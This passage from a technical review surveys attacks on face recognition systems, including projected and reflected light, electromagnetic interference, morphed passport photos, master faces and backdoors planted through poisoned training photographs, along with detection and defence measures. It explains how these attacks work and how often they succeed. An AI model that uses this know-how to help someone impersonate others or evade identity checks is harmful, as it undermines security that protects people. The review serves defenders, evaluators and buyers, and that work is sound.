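Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, tried to correct for both skin and camera effects by using software to simulate how projected and natural light reflect from skin and how a camera then processes the image. They report that the method works both in digital tests and on real faces. *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that misalignment was a negligible problem in 50 physical tests. The model uses reflectance data for Asian skin and the spectrum of sunlight, so it may be less accurate for other skin tones or under office lamps.

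In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (2025), another projection study, similarity scores fell by only 14% on average when the attack moved from the digital image to the physical world. The tests included commercial systems. The success rate can fall by a different percentage, because an attack works only if its score stays above the system's threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, an attack that scores 0.50 digitally would drop to 0.43 in the room and still work, but one that scores 0.45 would drop to 0.39 and fail.

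Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that the projection attack ProjAttacker needs dedicated equipment and controlled lighting. *VIPA* (2026), a study of projector attacks on image recognition in general, reports that earlier attacks were often hard to make both effective and inconspicuous, particularly in complex scenes or changing light.

### Reflected faces

*Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) lays one person's face over another's with an illusion from Victorian theatres, which used a sheet of glass to reflect a hidden actor and make a ghost appear on stage. The camera films the attacker through the glass and also records a faint reflection of the target's face, which is shown on a bright screen. The attacker needs no access to the recognition model.

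Photographs of 100 people, shown on a laptop in the attacker's position, replaced live participants. A tablet supplied the reflections and a phone recorded the result. The table shows the share of pictures that each of five openly available models matched to the wrong person, at an FMR of 1%.

| Model | Matched the target | Matched a third person | Videos with at least one wrong match |
|---|---|---|---|
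| MagFace | 0% | 0.04% | 2% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 0% | 22% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% | 0% | 27% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 0.4% | 19% |
| ArcFace | 0% | 13.5% | 81% |

The 32.75% success rate that Fitzsimmons and Czajka highlight is ArcFace's result at an even looser setting, a false match rate (FMR) of 5%. Most of those matches were to a third person whose face was in neither image, so they would be of little use to an intruder trying to pass as a particular employee.

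At an FMR of 1%, about one in 100 strangers would match the target without an attack, so the reflection multiplied that rate by five to seven for AdaFace and buffalo_l. A door lock would normally use an FMR hundreds or thousands of times lower, and the experiment does not show whether the attack would work at that setting. The figures are averages over weak and strong reflections, so the strongest reflections probably succeeded more often. The attack worked least often on MagFace, but MagFace failed to recognise about 15% of the faces even without a reflection.

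### Interference with the camera

The same two researchers, Fitzsimmons and Czajka, also interfered with the camera itself in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026). A radio-frequency signal near an unmodified phone disrupted how its sensor reads out the image, producing coloured vertical lines across the picture. The team used one model of Samsung phone to film photographs of 50 people displayed on a laptop screen, and compared the results for seven recognition programs at a false match rate of 0.1%.

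| Program | FNMR without interference | FNMR with interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

The model with the 100% miss rate, DINOv3, is a general-purpose vision model from Meta, trained on unlabelled images rather than on face identities. VeriLook's result is the most relevant for buyers. It failed in every frame for 11 of the 50 people and worked for the rest. The small increases for the first three programs could be due to chance.

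The rates are uncertain for two reasons. The researchers set each threshold using 1,225 pairs of different people, so an FMR of 0.1% rests on about one pair. They also measured missed matches by comparing frames from the same video clip, so both pictures in each comparison were disturbed. A phone or passport gate would compare a disturbed picture with a clean stored one, which could be harder even for the two programs that made no errors.

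Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that interference made VGG-Face accept 96% of people as somebody else at an FMR of 5%. This is weak evidence for impersonation because, by the gallery formula, a person compared with 49 strangers at that setting has a 92% chance of at least one false match even without interference. For now, the attack looks more useful for stopping a camera from recognising people. In the experiment, the equipment was within about three centimetres of the phone.

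The researchers recommend models trained with the ArcFace method as the best defence because buffalo_l and antelopev2 both use it. But GhostFaceNet also uses it and was not immune, and the model called ArcFace had the highest rate of wrong matches in the reflection experiment. The training method therefore does not protect against every way of disturbing a picture.

### What liveness detection checks

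Liveness detection, the usual name for presentation attack detection on faces, checks that a living person is in front of the camera. Passive methods use only the picture and check it for unusual noise or the fine pattern of a screen. Active methods require the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some systems add an infrared camera or a depth sensor, which can tell a flat photograph from a face.

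The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test and report these checks. Its main measures are:

- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate), the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate), the share of genuine users whom it rejects as attacks
- IAPAR (impostor attack presentation accept rate), the share of impersonation attacks that get past the whole system, including the face comparison.

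Suppose a laboratory presents 200 printed photographs and 100 masks, and the detector accepts 4 photographs and 30 masks. The APCER is 2% for photographs and 30% for masks. A combined figure of 11% would hide the weakness against masks, so testers report each kind of attack separately. If the face comparison then accepts 20 of those 30 masks, the IAPAR for masks is 20 out of 100, or 20%. A low APCER for paper, screens and masks does not show how well the detector handles projected light, which requires its own test.

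### A live face under altered light

A person with a pattern projected on their face still blinks, has depth and can turn their head on request, so a liveness detector would correctly classify them as live. It can stop the attack only by detecting the abnormal light.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that detectors designed for printed pictures and masks would be inadequate against projected light, but did not test any. Liu and colleagues chose a projector partly because it leaves the face uncovered, while masks often fail liveness checks. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide identity, reports that the field still lacks standard tests of liveness detection under varied lighting. Without them, buyers cannot compare how well products perform in such conditions.

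The reflection experiment included three liveness detectors, with thresholds intended to reject 1% of genuine faces. They accepted 80% to 96% of pictures with strong reflections. But they also accepted 90% to 95% of pictures without any reflection, which they should have rejected because the pictures showed a face on a laptop screen. Adding the reflection made two of the three detectors slightly more likely to reject the pictures. The experiment shows that these detectors are poor at spotting screens, but it does not show how they would respond to a live person behind glass.

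Extra sensors help against simple copies of a face but can be attacked in other ways. Li et al. (2023), in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, used light to mislead systems that recognise a face by its three-dimensional shape. Many such systems measure depth by projecting a known pattern and recording how the face distorts it, so an attacker's light can corrupt the measurement. *Red Bleed* describes how to turn an ordinary video into one that passes for a real face on an infrared camera. The attack worked on a commercial module for Windows Hello, Microsoft's face log-in, and Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

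Operators could also look for the attack directly. Zhou and colleagues point out that software can find infrared spots in a picture before the comparison. They consider an infrared filter on the lens impractical because surveillance cameras need infrared at night.

This kind of testing does not cover interference with the sensor. Fitzsimmons and Czajka count projected patterns and patterned glasses as presentation attacks, but not electromagnetic interference, because it acts on the camera rather than on what the camera sees. They suggest that future versions of the standard include such interference.

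### Telling an attack from bad lighting

It is hard to tell from a missed match alone what caused it. A dim room and an attacker's infrared lamp can both leave the software with no usable face, and the log records a failure in both cases. The image may not show the cause either. For example, Wei and colleagues describe an attack that changes the lighting but leaves the face looking naturally lit.

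Investigators can also check footage of other people filmed at the same place. A badly placed lamp keeps affecting many of them, particularly those of similar height or skin tone, whereas an attack affects one person or a short period. Room light also falls on clothes and walls, while infrared spots aimed at a face show up as purple patches mainly on the skin. Electromagnetic interference leaves lines across the whole picture, including the background. A faulty sensor may do the same, but its lines will remain after a particular visitor leaves.

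Wrong matches can be better evidence of an attack than missed ones. Poor pictures sometimes raise the scores of strangers, but poor light is unlikely to favour the same employee on every attempt, so repeated high scores for one person with access to a building would be suspicious. An investigator could also run the saved pictures through an unrelated algorithm. If only the original system finds a strong match, someone may have designed the light for that system. If both find one, it could still be an attack, since patterns designed for FaceNet also fooled a commercial product in 15 of 25 attempts.

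The most direct check is to photograph the same person again at the same spot, in the same room light, while a staff member watches. If recognition now works normally, the room's lighting probably did not cause the first error.

As with the attack detectors in the 2025 competition, even a good sign of an attack gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a gate has 1,000 failures caused by poor light for every one caused by an attack, and a sign appears in 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary failures. About ten ordinary failures will show the sign for every 0.9 attacks that do, so a failure with the sign has about an 8% chance of being an attack. A second, independent sign that is equally reliable raises the chance to about 89%. The operator needs to keep the pictures as well as the scores to check for either sign.

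## Faces that match more than one person: morphs and master faces

Patterned glasses and projected light change a face in ways that a network handles badly, while morphs and master faces rely on the tolerance that every face recognition system needs. People age, grow beards and change expression, so a stored photograph has to match a range of faces, and one face can fall within the range of several people. A morph is a photograph blended from two people so that it matches both. A master face is a generated face meant to match many people whom the attacker has never seen.

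### One passport for two people

*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) introduced the morph as a threat to border control. In its example, a wanted man who cannot use his own passport asks a friend with no criminal record to apply for one with a photograph blended from both their faces. If the photograph looks enough like the friend, the official accepts it, and both men can then use the passport at an automated gate. The passport is genuine, so it passes every check for forgery (Ferrara and Franco, 2022, *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*). The attack is possible because many countries let applicants supply their own photographs.

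The 2014 study showed that recognition software could match a morph to both people, but its evidence was limited. The survey *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020) lists the first collection of morphs by Ferrara's group as 14 images, too few to show how often the attack works.

Travellers have since used morphs at real borders. An official from Slovenia's interior ministry described cases that seem to have begun in 2020, when several passengers on one flight passed through automated gates with morphed passports. An alert Polish border guard caught one of them. According to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, the travellers had paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros each and wanted to claim refugee status in Canada. Nobody knows how many other morphed passports are in use, because a successful one looks like any other.

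### Why a blend can match both people

Imagine the embeddings of photographs of two women, Maria and Elena, as points on a line. The software declares a match between any two photographs whose embeddings are no more than 6 units apart.

Maria (0) ———— blend (5) ———— Elena (10)

Maria and Elena are 10 units apart, so the software correctly tells them apart. The blend is 5 units from each, so it matches both. The operator could tighten the limit to 4 units, which would exclude the blend. But an old photograph of Maria might be 4.5 units from her face today, and the gate would then reject her too.

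Most systems compare angles instead of distances along a line. A good model places two strangers about 90 degrees apart, which gives a similarity score of about 0. A blend halfway between them is 45 degrees from each and scores 0.71 with both. Ordinary changes in appearance lower that score. If two photographs of the same person typically score 0.80, the blend would score about 0.71 × 0.80 = 0.57 with a new photograph of either person, well above a threshold of 0.40.

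Tests roughly support the idea that a network places a blended photograph halfway between the faces it combines, though the position need not be exact. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), a NIST report, shows score distributions in which morphs score lower than genuine pairs and higher than pairs of strangers, with many morphs above the match threshold.

### Better recognition and morphs

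A more accurate algorithm can accept more morphs. It gives strangers lower scores, so the operator can lower the threshold without raising the false match rate (FMR). It also gives two photographs of the same person a higher score, and the morph's score rises too. The figures below are invented, and both models have the same FMR.

| Model | Threshold | Typical score, same person | Blend's score with each person | Result |
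|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.46 | No match with either |
| Better | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.57 | Match with both |

More accurate face recognition models tend to be more vulnerable to morphs, which *TetraLoss* (2024) calls the "morphing attack paradox". Researchers measure this vulnerability with the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both people. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), FaceNet accepted 83% of one set of morphs for both people, while the less accurate VGG-Face accepted 22%. ArcFace, a newer model than FaceNet, accepted 60%, so the pattern was not perfectly regular. *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?* (2022) also found that the better recognisers were more vulnerable.

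NIST's 2022 results show the same tendency, with some exceptions. Each of the four algorithms in the table used a threshold that gave an FMR of one in 10,000.

| Algorithm | Genuine pairs missed | Morphs that matched both people |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose algorithm | 1.2% | 39% |
| Cybercore | under 1% | 24% |
| Tinkoff | 2.4% | 11% |
| Algorithm designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

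Cybercore's algorithm missed fewer genuine pairs than the general-purpose one and accepted fewer morphs, so an algorithm's accuracy does not determine how vulnerable it is to morphs. But the algorithm that best resisted morphs would turn away 112 of every 1,000 honest travellers, compared with 12 for the general-purpose one.

Face recognition was still vulnerable to morphs in 2026. At a workshop in May, Mei Ngan of NIST showed results for algorithms from Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Over seven years, their rates of missed matches had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had improved little or not at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. In *Printed and Scanned* (2026), up to 96% of one type of morph matched both people, or 97% after printing and scanning. Those figures probably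 come from a loose threshold, with a false match rate of 1%, so a border gate would accept fewer morphs.

There is a good argument that face recognition would resist morphs better if it were more accurate at telling similar-looking people apart. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) argues that a system with this ability would not accept a blend, because the blend is itself a slightly different face. Ngan made a similar point in May, suggesting that the morphing problem may disappear if developers solve "the twins problem". In recent years, though, developers have mostly improved accuracy by teaching models to ignore differences between photographs of one person, and such models ignore the differences in a morph too.

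Models can also be trained specifically to resist morphs. The TetraLoss method adjusts the embeddings of an existing model, while *MorphGuard* (2025) trains a new model on photographs that include morphs. Both aim to place a morph's embedding away from those of the two people in it instead of between them, and MorphGuard improved resistance on a public benchmark. A border agency would judge any such method by how many honest travellers it turns away.

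### Detecting morphs

An agency can instead add a separate detector. Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photograph, such as one sent with a passport application, for traces of blending. Differential detectors compare it with a photograph known to be genuine, such as one from a camera at a border gate, and usually use face recognition to check whether the two faces belong to the same person.

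*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that algorithms checking a single image for morphing generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they falsely flagged 1% of genuine photographs. The exception was a University of Bologna program, which missed 5% of morphs made with the university's own method.

Morph detectors still work best on morphs made with software they have trained on. NIST reported in August 2025 that, at a 1% false alarm rate, the best single-image detectors catch up to 100% of these morphs, but accuracy can fall to well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. A passport office cannot control which software a fraudster uses, so the lower figure is the safer guide to how a detector will perform.

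Printing makes morphs harder to detect. Many countries accept paper photographs and scan them, which smooths away fine traces of blending but keeps the overall shape of the face that recognition software relies on. In NIST's 2020 test, most detectors flagged nearly all scanned photographs as morphs, including genuine ones.

Differential detectors work better on morphs made with unfamiliar software. In NIST's 2025 figures, the best caught 72% to 90% of morphs, again with false alarms on 1% of genuine photographs. A leading detector caught 64% to 91% in 2022, so progress at that false alarm rate seems to have been modest, although the test images may have changed. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the same 2022 detector missed every morph.

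A 1% false alarm rate is a heavy burden at an airport. At that rate, a leading algorithm has roughly a 72% chance of catching a morph, according to a figure Ngan gave in May 2026. If 20,000 honest travellers and one person with a morphed passport used the gates in a day, it would stop about 200 of the honest travellers and would still have a 28% chance of missing the impostor. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. NIST now ranks detectors in its ongoing *FATE MORPH* test at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. It has also begun to test "demorphing" software, which tries to recover the original faces from a blend.

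### NIST's advice to agencies

Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, advise agencies to set a morph detector's threshold according to risk. A passport office that expects few morphs might set it high enough that staff can review every flagged photograph each day. An agency that enrols people remotely might set it lower and ask anyone flagged to come to an office. At a gate that already rejects too many travellers, an agency could make the face comparison slightly less strict when it adds a detector, though this would let in more ordinary impostors. The agency could also skip the morph check for passports from countries where officials take the photograph.

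A flag should lead to an investigation. With only one photograph, an examiner can look for visible faults and inconsistent file data, then compare the picture with the applicant's earlier ones. At a border, Ngan and Grother recommend taking a fresh, high-quality picture and comparing three scores. For example, the gate picture and the fresh one might score 0.85, while the passport photograph and the fresh one score only 0.55. If the passport is two years old and genuine pairs taken that far apart normally score about 0.75, the photograph may be a morph. If the passport is nine years old, ageing, injury or surgery could explain the gap.

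Searching the agency's own records can help detect a morph when someone renews a passport. A genuine new photograph should match the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph would match pictures of one or both of the people in it with somewhat lower scores. In the 2022 tests, this was promising for renewals but ineffective for new applicants, who have no earlier pictures to compare.

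Ngan and Grother consider it more effective to keep morphs out of passports, by having staff take the photograph or using booths that send it directly to the agency. Norway and Sweden took photographs live by 2022, and Germany planned to start in 2025. Ferrara and Franco agree that this is the best remedy but doubt that every country will adopt it. Passports issued earlier also remain valid for years. Some of these hold fingerprints, which officials usually collect in person, so a border officer can check those instead of the face.

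### Nine faces for half a population

A morph needs an accomplice and photographs of both people. In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) tested whether an attacker could make one face that matches many people without any information about them. They used StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly produces candidates and keeps those that match the most people. They compared the candidates with one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and attacked three recognition models, Dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace.

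| Model | Matched by one face, among people not used in the search | Matched by at least one of nine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 21.6% | 63.9% |
| FaceNet | 16.6% | 43.8% |
| SphereFace | 17.6% | 44.2% |

At the thresholds for FaceNet and SphereFace, which gave an FMR of about 0.1%, an ordinary stranger would match about one person in 1,000, but one master face matched more than 160 in 1,000. The one-face column is a better guide than the nine-face column to how the attack would work on new users of the same model, because its results come from 1,711 people whom the search had not seen. The nine-face results come from the same people used to find the faces.

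An attacker would also have to get the generated image past the camera and any liveness detection, which the study did not test.

### Crowded regions among the embeddings

Shmelkin and colleagues attribute their success to an uneven spread of embeddings. If embeddings were spread evenly in every direction, no point would be close to many of them. Even a random search, with 26,400 tries in each of five runs, found faces that matched 5% to 10% of the unseen people.

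A master face is geometrically similar to a morph, but it lies near the centre of many people's faces instead of two. Suppose the members of a large group score 0.20 against each other on average, below the match threshold of 0.40. The centre of the group then scores about √0.20 = 0.45 with a typical member, so a face there matches most of the group even though few members match each other. If the average score were 0, the centre would match almost nobody.

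Such regions can form where a model separates people poorly, as it does for groups with higher false match rates. The master faces tended to look old. Shmelkin and colleagues note that white men over 60 are the third most common group in LFW and usually vary less than younger men, so one face can match more of them. Few of the nine faces were women's, as expected from a collection of mostly men.

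A centre in the embedding space may not correspond to a realistic face. For Dlib, nine centres covered 92% of the embeddings, but when the team converted them directly into pictures, Dlib's detector recognised only two as faces, and the best picture matched about 2% of people. The search had to look for points that a realistic face could produce, which is one reason its coverage was lower.

### The 2022 reply

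Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the published master faces and similar ones from another group on six newer models, including ArcFace and MagFace. They used three photograph collections, among them all of LFW. At an FMR of 0.1%, a master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, and its scores closely resembled those of ordinary strangers.

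Shmelkin's faces did no better on LFW, where they matched 0.03% to 0.07% of people, even though the search had used those same people. The change of model therefore explains the failure better than the change of population. Nine faces at the highest rate would match at most 2.8% of people, compared with 44% to 64% in the original study.

Terhörst and colleagues conclude that each set of master faces exploits regions that one model separates poorly. They also argue that people in such a region already resemble each other and might match each other anyway. That can explain only part of the original result. If 200 of 1,000 people all matched one another, those matches alone would produce a false match rate of about 4%, forty times the rate at the thresholds used. Most of the people around a master face must therefore be distinguishable from each other, as Maria and Elena are.

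The reply shows that master faces made for one model are of little use against another, and Shmelkin's group had not claimed otherwise. It can't rule out master faces for newer models, because nobody in that experiment searched for faces against them. Shmelkin's group later extended the search to newer models and a more racially diverse collection in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022).

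Terhörst and colleagues also considered a model that separates everyone perfectly. They calculated that, at a threshold comparable to an FMR of 0.1%, an embedding of 128 numbers would have room for roughly 10²⁶ distinct people, of whom at most about 70,000 could surround a single master face. They fitted their formulas to embeddings of three to ten numbers and extrapolated, so only the rough size of the gap is meaningful, and no real model separates people perfectly. But the calculation suggests that master faces should become less effective as models spread people more evenly.

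### Attacks that use ordinary errors

Morph and master face attacks use a face that the model would confuse with others anyway, so they don't need a hidden pattern that makes the network malfunction. The rarity of such faces in ordinary use is no protection, because the attacker deliberately finds one. A false match rate of 0.1% is an average over pairs of strangers, and it can be accurate even if one unusual face matches a sixth of the population.

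Morphs and master faces need different defences. A door lock could require a match from a second, unrelated algorithm, which would probably reject a master face made for the first. This check would help much less against a morph, which many algorithms accept because it contains real features of both people.

Operators can also look for crowded regions before an attacker does. Shmelkin and colleagues report anecdotally, without data, that the same faces appear repeatedly among a system's false matches. Operators could search their records for enrolled people who match many strangers, then ask them for a better photograph or set a stricter threshold for their accounts.

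## Poisoned training photographs

Master faces exploit crowded regions that training accidentally leaves among the embeddings. Someone who can slip photographs into the training set can create a similar weakness on purpose, an attack called data poisoning. As with an unbalanced collection, the resulting errors come from flawed training data, but here the flaws are deliberate.

Attackers usually poison a training set to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err when a chosen sign appears. An employee or contractor who helps collect photographs could do this. Some people also alter photographs of themselves before posting them online, to keep companies from recognising them.

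### Sunglasses as the sign

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a backdoor that made a face recognition network identify people wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, the target. The training set held about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The researchers took photographs of other people, drew purple sunglasses on them with software and labelled each one with the target's name. With only 57 of these pictures in the training set, the network identified about 90% of faces wearing the glasses as the target, with a probability of at least 0.85.

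Poisoned networks identified 97.5% to 98.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 97.83% for a network trained on clean data. They never misidentified people wearing other glasses as the target.

Ordinary training creates the backdoor. The network adjusts its numbers to reduce

total loss = Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ loss(x′ⱼ, t)

The first sum runs over the correctly labeled photographs xᵢ, with names yᵢ. The second runs over the poisoned photographs x′ⱼ, all labeled with the target's name t. The poisoned photographs show different faces and share only the glasses, so the easiest way to reduce the second sum is to link the glasses to the target. The network can learn this link and still handle faces without the glasses as before.

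The 57 photographs made up about one in 10,000 of the training set. But the set averaged about 470 photographs per person, so roughly one in nine of those labeled with the target's name would be poisoned. Anyone who looked through them would probably notice strangers in purple sunglasses.

To make the glasses harder to see in the training photographs, Chen and colleagues blended 20% of the glasses' colour with 80% of the original picture. Adding 57 training photographs with faint purple sunglasses was still enough for the full-strength glasses to work more than 90% of the time. Faint black frames, which cover less of the face, required about ten times as many photographs. Each blended photograph still shows a stranger's face under the target's name, but in a large web collection that might pass for one of the many ordinary labelling mistakes.

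The team also tested real glasses on five people, photographing each from five angles. They poisoned the training set with pictures of four people and some software-edited ones, then tested the fifth person. With real sunglasses, 40 poisoned photographs were enough for two of the five people to pass as the target in every picture. For the other three, some pictures failed even with 200 poisoned photographs. Each person had only five test pictures, so these results are rough.

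### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The test set had 12,830 photographs, ten of each person. If one of them had shown someone in the purple sunglasses, the resulting error would have lowered the accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points, whereas the poisoned networks' accuracy varied by up to half a point.

A test of the false match rate has the same weakness, because it compares strangers who are not wearing the sign. Even a test of a million pairs could miss the backdoor. To find it, the tester would have to guess the sign exactly, since a similar pair of glasses would not trigger it.

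The printed frames in the 2016 experiments had to be designed for a finished model and a particular wearer. A backdoor works with glasses from a shop, and anyone who knows which glasses trigger it can use it.

### Which objects work

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested seven objects as backdoor triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without the objects, then retrained the last layers of three existing networks to recognise those ten people. A quarter of the training photographs showed the chosen object and were labelled with the target's name. The table shows how often the object made each network name the target. Without a backdoor, this would happen about 10% of the time.

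| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The earrings also lowered DenseNet's accuracy on ordinary photographs to 63%, which would reveal the attack. The earrings failed because of their position. When the researchers used software to move them onto the face, the attack on VGG16 succeeded 99% of the time. Moving the sunglasses off the face cut their success rate to 81%. Face recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, so they learn little from an object at its edge.

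A quarter of the training set is a large share, but the set held only about 430 clean photographs, so the attacker needed roughly 140 poisoned ones. That is close to the numbers in the 2017 experiments.

Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplied the photographs of only 10 of 75 people and poisoned a quarter of those photographs. Sunglasses, bandanas and tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, dots 85% and tape 68%. The attacker does not have to photograph people wearing the object, because sunglasses and bandanas added to the training photographs with software created backdoors that real ones could trigger.

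### Backdoors in a complete system

The networks in these experiments choose from a fixed list of names, whereas most products compare embeddings after other networks have processed the picture. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether a backdoor still works in a system that finds a face, aligns it, checks that it belongs to a live person and then compares embeddings. They built 20 such systems and tried 15 attacks, putting a backdoor in one network at a time.

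The target need not appear in the training data, but the attacker needs an accomplice. First, an insider enrols while wearing the sign. The backdoor gives every face with the sign a similar embedding, so anyone else who wears it matches the insider's stored picture. The survival rate is

survival = share of faces found × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched

With a small patch on the face and a backdoor in the embedding network, the attack's overall success rate was 19.7% (99.2% × 20.3% × 97.6%). The backdoor worked almost every time, but the liveness check rejected about four in five faces.

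| Network with the backdoor | Sign | Accepted as live | Pairs matched | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector | Small patch | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Face detector | Faint pattern over the whole face | 77% | 99% | 75% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 77% | 48% | 37% |
| Liveness check | Faint pattern over the whole face | 94% | 67% | 61% |
| Embedding network | Small patch | 20% | 98% | 20% |
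| Embedding network | Faint pattern over the whole face | 76% | 87% | 64% |

The faint patterns survived best, but they would be hard to put on a real face. Among triggers that people could easily wear, glasses did best, with a backdoor in the liveness check. A buyer who tests only the embedding network would miss this backdoor.

The systems without a backdoor matched about 5% of pairs of different people. Their match threshold was therefore very loose, and a stricter one might stop more of the attacks.

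Le Roux and colleagues also tested a beige sticky note as the sign, photographing ten people nine times over two days. Up to 70% of pairs of different people matched. When the two pictures came from different days, the rate fell to about 20%, which the team attributes to changes in conditions such as lighting. An insider's picture may be months old when the attacker arrives, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate for a real attack.

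The team also tried to plant a backdoor that, like a master face, would match many enrolled people without needing an insider. It worked at most 15% of the time on average against the embedding network alone, and less than 10% of the time in a complete system.

### Safeguards during training

A developer can run several other face detectors over the training pictures and remove those where the results disagree with the labels. For the embedding network, Le Roux and colleagues recommend a large training set with many people and a limit on photographs per person. In their tests, the backdoor failed when fewer than about one training photograph in 2,000 carried the sign. At that rate, an attacker would need about 2,500 poisoned photographs in a set of five million, and a limit of 200 per person would prevent the attacker from putting them all under one name. Large modern collections may therefore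 be harder to poison than the 2017 result with 57 photographs suggests.

Another safeguard relies on how quickly the network learns each identity. A sign is simpler than a face, so the network learns to recognise the poisoned identity before the others. After every 500 batches of training pictures, the researchers removed the identity the network had learned fastest, until they had removed ten. In all five networks they tried, the backdoor had stopped working by batch 3,000. Losing ten people out of thousands matters little to the developer, but an attacker who spread poisoned photographs across many names might get past this defence.

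### Comparing detection methods

Wenger and colleagues tested four published detection methods on networks trained on photographs poisoned with the six successful objects. Researchers had previously tested these methods only on marks added by software, such as a small block of random pixels.

| Method | What it looks for | What the checker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small change that makes the network give every face the same name | The network and clean photographs | Found the backdoor in 0% to 60% of networks, depending on the object |
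| Spectral Signatures | Training photographs that cause unusual patterns inside the network | The network and its training photographs | Found 41% to 45% of poisoned photographs |
| Activation Clustering | Training photographs that activate different units from the rest | The network and its training photographs | Found 41% to 54% of poisoned photographs |
| STRIP | Pictures whose result stays the same after blending with other pictures | Pictures submitted in use and the network's answers | Found 11% to 41% of pictures with the sign |

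Activation Clustering also wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs, so it did no better than choosing at random. Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining the network lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points, because enough poisoned photographs remained for the attack to work.

Some defenses against poisoned training photographs assume that a poisoned picture activates the network in an unusual way. A block of random pixels does, but sunglasses also appear in clean photographs and activate many of the same units as an ordinary face. STRIP, a defense that blends pairs of pictures, fails on sunglasses because they fade in the blend, while a bright block of pixels stays visible.

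Simpler defenses also failed in 2017. Counting photographs per person did not expose the target, because the number already varied widely from person to person. Discarding the 5% of photographs that differed most from the average removed none of the poisoned ones. Starting from a network trained on clean photographs and retraining only its last layer made the attack harder, but it still succeeded 93% of the time with 230 poisoned photographs.

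### What a buyer can check

Someone who buys a finished model usually does not receive the training photographs, so the buyer cannot use Spectral Signatures or Activation Clustering, which both need those photographs. The buyer can ask whether the developer limited the number of photographs per person or removed suspicious identities, but cannot confirm the answer.

The buyer can photograph staff wearing common objects and check whether similarity scores between different people rise when they wear the same one. Some rise is normal, as when two strangers both wear masks. A large jump for green sunglasses but not for blue ones would be suspicious. This test can find only signs that the buyer thinks of trying, and a sign can be as subtle as make-up, according to *From Detection to Correction* (2025).

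Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, automated the search for the object that triggers a backdoor. Given a network with a backdoor, their method put the right object among its five best guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple search through the options. It still missed the trigger about a quarter of the time, so a search that finds nothing does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

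Buyers can also check pictures while the system is in use. *From Detection to Correction* proposes using a model that handles both images and text to look for backdoor triggers in each picture, then adding noise to disable them. Retraining or pruning the network instead takes a lot of computation for a large system and happens only after the damage is done.

Adding a second, unrelated algorithm, which helps against master faces, also offers some protection against a backdoor, even when nobody knows the sign that triggers it. Le Roux and colleagues consider this kind of defence demanding because it requires running several networks at once, at least one of them clean. Two suppliers may also have trained their algorithms on the same public collection, and therefore on the same poisoned pictures.

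### Poisoning a stored face

An attacker can also poison one user's stored pictures without changing the network. Some phones add new pictures of their owner over time, to keep up with ageing or a new beard. Apple's Face ID may do this after a successful unlock, or after a failed attempt if the person quickly enters the right passcode.

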